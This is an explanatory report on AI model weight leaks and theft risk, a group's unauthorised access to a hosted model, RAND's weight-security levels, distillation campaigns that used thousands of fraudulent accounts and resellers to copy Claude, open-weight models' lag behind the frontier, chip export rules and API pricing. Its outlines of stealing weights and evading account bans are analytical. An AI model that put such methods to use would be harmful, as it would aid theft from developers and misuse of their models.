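Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan shortly before its official release. Users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. The developer was about to publish the weights, so the leak brought that kind of abuse forward by only a few days.

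Hackers stole NovelAI's image model on 6 October 2022, three days after the company, which sells subscriptions to a service for writing stories and making pictures, launched its image generator. *NovelAI Mirror*, a user's page on Hugging Face, says the hackers released the model file and other people built installers for it, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could use it without a subscription. NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, which was already free, so the leak gave the public a better way to draw anime characters but not a new level of ability.

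Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody uploaded them as a torrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other's computers, and posted the link on 4chan. Three days later Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies. Hugging Face complied, but people kept sharing the torrent. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a report that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

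Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called the leak predictable in a letter to Meta's chief executive. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They also noted that Meta called the episode a leak while its chief AI scientist was describing open models as key to the company's commercial success.

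The largest LLaMA model did about as well as PaLM and Chinchilla, two of Google's research models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished months earlier and began selling eleven days after the leak, was much stronger. But LLaMA gave hobbyists a capable model to adapt, and much of the open-model work that worried Google's engineers that spring began with it. In July 2023 Meta let anyone download its successor, Llama 2, and use it in most commercial products. The leak may have encouraged this decision, though Meta also had commercial reasons to publish.

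In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. The copy was quantised, which means its numbers were rounded to save memory, usually with some loss of quality. Mensch did not demand its removal, and joked that the uploader might consider giving credit. Enthusiasts adapted Miqu, particularly for writing fiction, but Mistral released a stronger hosted model the next month.

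The leak of Llama 3.1 405B mattered least of the five, although it was the most capable model. The weights appeared online on 22 July 2024, one day before Meta published them. At two bytes per parameter, the file was about 810 gigabytes. Many people who started downloading it would not have finished before the official release, and very few had computers that could run it.

In a suspected leak in 2025, pages for OpenAI's gpt-oss models reportedly appeared briefly on Hugging Face a few days before OpenAI published the weights in August. It is unclear whether anyone got a complete copy. No leak as large as LLaMA's has become widely known since then.

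### Why sharing weights is risky

Apart from NovelAI's model, all of these had already gone to people outside the company or were about to become public. When a developer sends out weights, it depends on the honesty and security of every recipient. Suppose a company gives a file to 200 organisations, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks it is

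1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. Anthropic could admit roughly 200 organisations to Project Glasswing at much lower risk because it gave them hosted access and kept the file.

No closed language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is known to have leaked, and neither the companies nor any government has confirmed a theft of such a model's weights in a widely reported case. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

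Thieves can also take valuable information without taking weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The files in the case concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres. They could help a competitor train its own models, but would not give it a copy of Google's.

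### Outsiders using Mythos

A small group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they used that person's access and guessed where the model was. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI.

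This was an access breach, despite the article's title. The group reportedly used Mythos without permission, but there is no public evidence that they took the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

The breach was still embarrassing because the group had been using Mythos for about two weeks and had not lost access when the story appeared. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks, but criminals with the same access could have spent those weeks looking for flaws in software that Glasswing partners were still trying to fix. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

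David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and said a breach "was bound to happen". That is a good argument against admitting more people than necessary. He also inferred that China must already have got in too, but this is a guess, since this group got in with an insider's help, which a foreign intelligence service might not have had.

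Anthropic had already accidentally leaked information about Mythos in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reports that Anthropic's publishing system made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. Some described the unreleased model, which Anthropic then confirmed it was testing with selected customers. Competitors learned from the leak that a stronger model was coming, but it did not give anyone access to the model.

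### RAND's five security levels

Guessing where a hosted model is takes much less skill than stealing a protected file from a frontier developer. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study, identified about 38 distinct ways to steal weights. In most cases an attacker needs only one of them to work. The study defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop:

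| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest staff | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
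| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

About a dozen of the methods are probably beyond anyone except a state, so a developer can be well protected against criminals and still lose its weights to an intelligence agency.

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and hire outside specialists to try to steal them. They also recommended watching for dishonest employees and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. For stronger protection, a developer can physically limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the model. If a link carries only one gigabyte an hour, a thief needs almost 34 days to copy an 810-gigabyte file, and the developer has that long to notice. The model's text answers to customers are small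 enough to pass through a fairly slow link.

Developers have published only rough indications of how secure they are. In May 2025 Anthropic said its new security measures for Claude Opus 4 should stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, but not the most sophisticated states. This corresponds roughly to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but it does not measure the company's current security. OpenAI's barriers failed to contain its own models before the July attack on Hugging Face, and they would probably not have stopped a determined state.

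All three companies may have improved their security without saying how, since a detailed account would help thieves. But a company's description of its own defences is weak evidence unless outsiders have tried to break them. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defences might take about five years. If that estimate is right, hosted models will remain vulnerable to theft by top intelligence agencies until about 2029.

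### Who gains from stolen weights

A government that stole the weights of Mythos would have little reason to publish them. Publishing them would reveal the theft, help Anthropic find out how it happened, and give the model to the government's own enemies. If the government kept the weights secret, it could use them for espionage or military planning while Anthropic and its customers believed they still had the model to themselves. People who think leaks will defeat a monopoly usually have a different kind of case in mind, like LLaMA, where one person publishes a file and everyone benefits.

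Such a theft would add one powerful member to the group with access, much as Howard predicted in 2023, without giving the public access. It could also leave people outside the vetting programmes worse off. A thief who took the weights that Fable and Mythos share would have the model without its filters and could train away most of the refusals. A hospital that had not been approved for Mythos would then face an attacker with an unrestricted model, while its own staff could use only the filtered one.

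Other thieves would behave differently. Criminals might demand a ransom or sell copies privately, and a private sale could eventually lead to a public leak. A rival company might use the weights to improve its own products. An employee who believed everyone should have the model might publish it, which would be the closest parallel to the LLaMA leak. A government that had fallen far behind might also publish stolen weights to destroy the leader's commercial advantage, although it could then no longer use them in secret.

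A stolen model also needs computers to run on. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks from July 2026 in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a state could use stolen weights for a few important operations, but selling the model to hundreds of millions of people would be much harder.

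The stolen model would lose value as its developer released better ones, unless the thief could train it further. But a spy agency might need it for only a few weeks to find flaws in another country's networks. If Anthropic learned of the theft, it would have a reason to give more defenders access to Mythos quickly, because the attacker would already have it.

### Copying a model through its answers

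Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it does not require a break-in. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Copying a competitor's model this way usually breaks the terms of service, and US companies also refuse some foreign customers, so the copier has to hide its identity.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

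Claude is not on sale in China, so the companies bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. A single request could look harmless, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because slight variations of such requests arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts.

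DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to an answer, which would help teach another model to work through similar problems. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so the grades could guide further training. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

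The practice continued after Anthropic's accusations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the company told US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that Anthropic also took the complaint to the White House.

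In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA named six companies that had allegedly collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a common, neutral technique.

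### How much the copying explains

Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US agencies went further, calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained this way.

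Nathan Lambert thinks this is exaggerated. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a large model. The other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, were big enough to help. He estimates that the two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training. But he does not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results, partly because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

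An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) helps explain why both sides can find evidence for their view. It trained a small Llama model on worked solutions from cheaper versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | School word problems solved | Competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
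| Solutions from Gemini | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The worked solutions greatly improved the model's performance on school problems. On the harder problems, they raised its score by only one to five percentage points over training on the final answers alone. A large Chinese model would start with far more knowledge than this small one and might learn more from solutions to hard problems. Even so, the results suggest that a student model does not automatically gain all of its teacher's abilities.

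Developers also do much of the work after the copying. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to make most of these attempts itself, so the developer needs its own chips and cannot substitute answers from Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says copied answers are most useful for starting a model in a subject where it is weak, such as advanced physics. He expects them to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise treats answers from frontier models as a good way to begin teaching a model to reason, but not as the main reason for Chinese progress.

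The agencies may have intelligence that Lambert has not seen. But the number of tokens a company collected does not show how much they improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do. Transformer concluded in July that nobody outside Moonshot knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. The evidence supports the view that copying saves time and money on particular skills, but that a company still needs good researchers and a lot of computing to use the copied data well.

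If American companies stopped the copying completely, the followers would probably fall somewhat further behind but keep competing. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because they lack the large stores of data that firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have from their own products.

### What restriction keeps from copiers

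Restricting a model limits what others can copy from it. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Ordinary Claude accounts, including fraudulent ones, did not have access to Mythos Preview during the campaign, so Alibaba could collect answers only from weaker models unless it got access to Mythos Preview another way. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

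Once Fable was on sale, copiers could learn from its programming and general reasoning, but because of its filters they got only an Opus model's answers on virology or writing exploits. This makes the most restricted abilities harder to copy by distillation. The general abilities can still spread to a competitor, and then to everyone if the competitor publishes its weights. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

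The US agencies suggested that developers subtly change their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had apologised in June for limiting Fable's help with AI development in much the same way. The agencies also suggested that developers inform legitimate researchers, but a developer that could reliably identify those researchers would have less need to deceive anyone.

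A developer could prevent more copying by closing its API and letting customers use the model only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do this, because other businesses need an API to build on its models and would switch to a competitor without one.

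## Published weights and their distance from the frontier

Nobody has to steal or copy a model whose developer publishes its weights. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On general tests, it did about as well as the best closed model of three months earlier. On hacking tests, open-weight models were roughly five to seven months behind the best closed models.

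### The models anyone can download

The scores below come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November comparison of open-weight models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Each score combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
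| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Released later |

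Kimi leads Tencent's model by more than Tencent's model leads Mistral's. Any estimate of how far the best open-weight model trails the frontier therefore mostly reflects the work of one company, Kimi's developer.

Alibaba may have a stronger model. According to Transformer, it previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 in July and described it as second only to Fable 5. Artificial Analysis listed only the small version in November, so Alibaba had probably not published the large one by then.

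The licences for published weights vary (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and Qwen models usually come under Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, alter and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for others to sign a separate agreement. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June, but two months later it gave GLM-5.3 a custom licence that requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

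None of these developers is known to publish everything an outsider would need to repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Counting back to the same score

To measure a lag, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and looks for the first day on which a closed model available to the public scored at least as well:

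lag = today's date − date a public closed model first reached that score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

Tests change over the years because models eventually get nearly everything right on the old ones. Raschka therefore used an Artificial Analysis index based on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who took different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of results, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never given the same test.

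Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days because the calculation keeps counting until a better open-weight model appears. If each new release is equally far behind when it comes out, then

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

If a developer publishes a model that is two months behind the frontier and takes six months to publish the next, the lag grows from two months to eight before the new model reduces it, and averages five. A developer that quotes only the lag on release day makes its models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

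Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. If the best closed model scores 330 in June and the next scores 340 in September, an open-weight model that scores 330 counts as level with June's model, while one that scores 331 counts as level with September's, so one point changes the lag by three months.

The lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Kimi was 14 points ahead of Ergo and 31 points behind Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, but both gaps come to about three months.

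*How far behind is open-source AI?*, which counts back in the same way on another Artificial Analysis index, found that the gap peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Extending past trends has worked badly. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a line through a similar set of results and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not trust the forecast, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count for Kimi was 93 days.

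### Why the estimates run from three months to nine

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. In June the Stimson Center cited Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models were six to nine months behind. Lambert shortened the range to perhaps three to five months in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 (Interconnects' *Kimi K3*). Raschka's figure for December is at the bottom of that revised range, so the two estimates are now close.

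The choice of tests accounts for more of the difference between estimates. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, but its *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A model can be close to the frontier in programming, where its developer has concentrated training, and much further behind on a task that few customers ask for.

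The cybersecurity estimate of six to seven months comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 was then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka and Epoch therefore measured different models as well as different skills.

Later evidence suggests a somewhat shorter lag in hacking. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days, or almost five months, after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has stayed about the same since.

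Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, but by November anybody with enough hardware could run a model with similar ability on these tests without approval. That was 211 days after the Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, and slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected in June. Approved defenders had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by then, so they were still ahead.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a well-known test, and the answers may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private tests and nine public ones. Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. The comparison used only about 110 results, so the exact difference is uncertain, and developers of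 closed models can also train for public tests. Still, a company with unusual work should expect a larger gap than the headline scores show.

Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff got on 24 February was already about as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about 282 days behind what Anthropic's engineers were using, rather than 177. Amazon presumably had Ergo before December too, so comparing both companies' internal models would give a lag between 177 and 282 days.

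A lag of months matters more on long jobs. Mozilla looked at how long a task can be, in skilled human time, before a model fails half the time. On this measure open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag was worth a factor of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

A closed model could take on tasks about 75% longer than an open-weight model released at the same time could. Mozilla found that either kind of model was good enough for tasks under eight hours.

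A fair estimate is that models with published weights trail the frontier by three to four months on general work and five to seven months on hacking. Private test results are consistent with a longer lag on work that doesn't resemble popular benchmarks.

### Meta stops publishing, then starts again

Meta, which had done more than any other American company to popularize open-weight models, launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from the company's work on Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built their projects on Llama. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the time that open models would follow.

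The first, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from its larger Muse models and published it under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face (2026). Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he also presented American open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington for support.

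In October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) describes it as the strongest American open-weight model of the time by a wide margin, though behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

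Meta had returned to publishing weights, but it kept its best model closed. A few days before it published Muse Spark Open, it announced Muse Wonder, a hosted model that Lambert ranks behind only Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark Open no longer competed with that flagship. Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, and Meta already had version 1.3.

Its licence is also restrictive. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement to put the model in their products. Anyone who builds a product on the model must display the words "Built with Muse". The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely use those outputs to train another model. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders.

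Other publishers hold models back for shorter periods. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October and published the weights in November. Mistral announced test scores for Large 4 before it released the weights. A few weeks of exclusive sales give a developer some income before other companies can host the same model and charge less for it.

If Chinese rivals stopped publishing, Meta would have less reason to publish anything close to its best model. Amazon and Nvidia are more likely to continue, because they sell computing, and people who download a model still need computers to run it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that "free AI should be great for chips", Transformer reported. But these companies benefit from any model people want to run, so they have little reason to spend what it would take to lead.

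Lambert thinks the long-term position of open models depends more on revenue than on ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company that publishes weights gets less of this feedback, because much of the use happens on other people's computers. But demand for open-weight models is growing. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who says use surged in one quarter because flagship models were "too expensive".

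### The November chip rule

Moonshot's next model depends partly on foreign computers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that the company had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely while they were in Thailand. American export controls already covered the chips themselves, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips outside China.

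From 19 November, a US rule restricted the rental of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. It requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to those companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

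The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful. But less frequent releases would increase the average lag considerably, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. If a model is two months behind on release day, the average lag is five months with a release every six months and eight months with a release every twelve. A company short of computing power would probably also be further behind on release day.

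The December estimates don't reflect any of this, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect. The rule's consequences should become visible in 2027, when the next major release is due or overdue.

Other Chinese developers may suffer less. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips, according to Transformer. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for everyone. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors in July that he expected the shortage to last at least three years.

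American open-weight models limit how far the public could fall behind the frontier without Chinese ones. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its predecessors had also become unavailable, people could still have downloaded Ergo in December, which would have left them six months behind the best closed model instead of three.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan supported open-weight models, and the Stimson Center wants the White House to keep supporting them, partly for the sake of influence abroad. Many poorer countries prefer open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt to local languages and needs, and if American companies don't offer good ones, Chinese companies will.

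Kimi K3 put that policy under strain in July. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, and one option was to put Moonshot, Kimi's developer, on the entity list, a trade blacklist. This would have discouraged American companies from using Kimi, but existing copies would have remained. Nearly 200 start-ups and AI companies asked the administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would favour Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mozilla, Washington had decided against a ban by September.

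People in Republican circles disagreed sharply. Dean Ball predicted that the administration would create legal uncertainty around Chinese models to discourage people from using them. David Sacks called it "completely unacceptable" to use uncertainty as a weapon against competitors, and accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open rivals. Ball replied that he expected this outcome but wasn't advocating it. He thought that without a major advance in safety, the national security consequences of publishing frontier weights would become too severe for governments to accept.

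Events since then have given Ball's view some support. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the updates. An open-weight model six months behind the best closed one is evidently good enough for this, and no provider can cut off an attacker's access to it by suspending an account.

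Security workers gave the nickname "Black October" to a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that same month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert has built and defended open models for years, so it matters that he is asking the question. The disclosures alone do not show that open-weight models caused them, since people also use closed models to find flaws. Finding a flaw is often the first step in fixing it, too.

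The Chinese government could also stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. In July it was reportedly considering tighter export controls on AI models and weights, to keep Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology. Such controls would reduce the influence China has gained from free models. Beijing might accept that loss if it believed its companies had taken the lead, or that their models were useful as weapons.

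A general ban in either country looks less likely than a limit on particular abilities. Meta already publishes a model's weights only if the model stays within the risk thresholds in the company's safety framework. If governments adopted similar thresholds, developers could keep publishing good models for programming and office work while holding models with the strongest hacking and biology abilities on their own servers. Open-weight models would then remain close to the frontier for most people but fall further behind in the subjects that Fable's filters already cover.

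### Why nobody can take a published model back

Deleting a published model's page doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A court can punish a company that openly keeps using a forbidden model, but it can do little about an anonymous user in another country.

Some people prepare for models being taken down. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a website that makes torrents of models from Hugging Face. While Hugging Face hosts a model, the torrent can fetch it from there. If the page disappears, people who have the file can keep sharing it. Each file has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one number in the weights would change the code, so a user can get a copy from a stranger and verify that it matches the original.

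Pirate Face's links can fail, although the site advertises them as links "that can never be taken down". If Hugging Face no longer hosts a model, its torrent works only while somebody with the whole file stays connected. Pirate Face showed seven people sharing Qwen3.8 27B (56 gigabytes) but only one sharing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (765 gigabytes). If Hugging Face removed the DeepSeek model and that person stopped sharing it, the link would stop working.

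The model would almost certainly survive elsewhere. Pirate Face reports about 497,000 downloads for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Many are repeat downloads, but cloud companies that sell access to the model also keep copies, and any of them could start a new torrent. A government could make such a model inconvenient to find and risky for businesses to use, but it would have to find every copy to eliminate the model.

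Publishing weights therefore sets a minimum level of publicly available AI that developers cannot later lower. Even if no developer published another model, people could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2027, when it would be 15 months behind the frontier by Raschka's method.

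## The money and hardware needed to use the strongest models

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, but a machine that can run it well costs several hundred thousand dollars. Customers can't own a copy of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are closed models, but they can ask either a short question for about six cents. Letting one of these closed models work all day can cost thousands of dollars.

### What a million tokens cost

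Developers charge API customers by the token, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input, the text the model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A customer who sends three or four pages of text, about 2,000 tokens, and gets a 1,000-token answer pays 1.6 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output. Reasoning is also billed as output, so if the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the total rises to about 86 cents.

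| Model | On sale from | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21 | $168 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

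Whether the best model became more expensive over the year is debatable. OpenAI's ordinary flagship in December 2025, GPT-5.2, had an output price of $14 (TestingCatalog, 2025), about a third of Astra's current price. But OpenAI also sold a stronger version, GPT-5.2 Pro, for four times Astra's current price.

The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens. A model that costs three times as much per token but writes a third as many tokens costs the same per job.

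Users save more by waiting than by shopping around. If prices keep falling by a factor of five to ten each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, a job that costs $100 now will cost $10 to $20 in a year.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge more for faster responses. Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to two and a half times as fast for double the price. OpenAI's fastest service, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra until the end of February 2027. From March it will cost six times the standard rate, or $240 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges less than the standard rate if the customer can wait a few hours.

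### What a subscription buys

Most people pay by the month instead. The table gives US prices.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | No fixed limit on everyday text chats with a small model |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | As above, with more images, files and data analysis |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Limited use of Astra |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Larger allowances; the $500 plan adds Ultrafast |
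| Claude Free | $0 | Limited use of smaller models |
| Claude Pro | $20 | A basic allowance; Fable costs extra |
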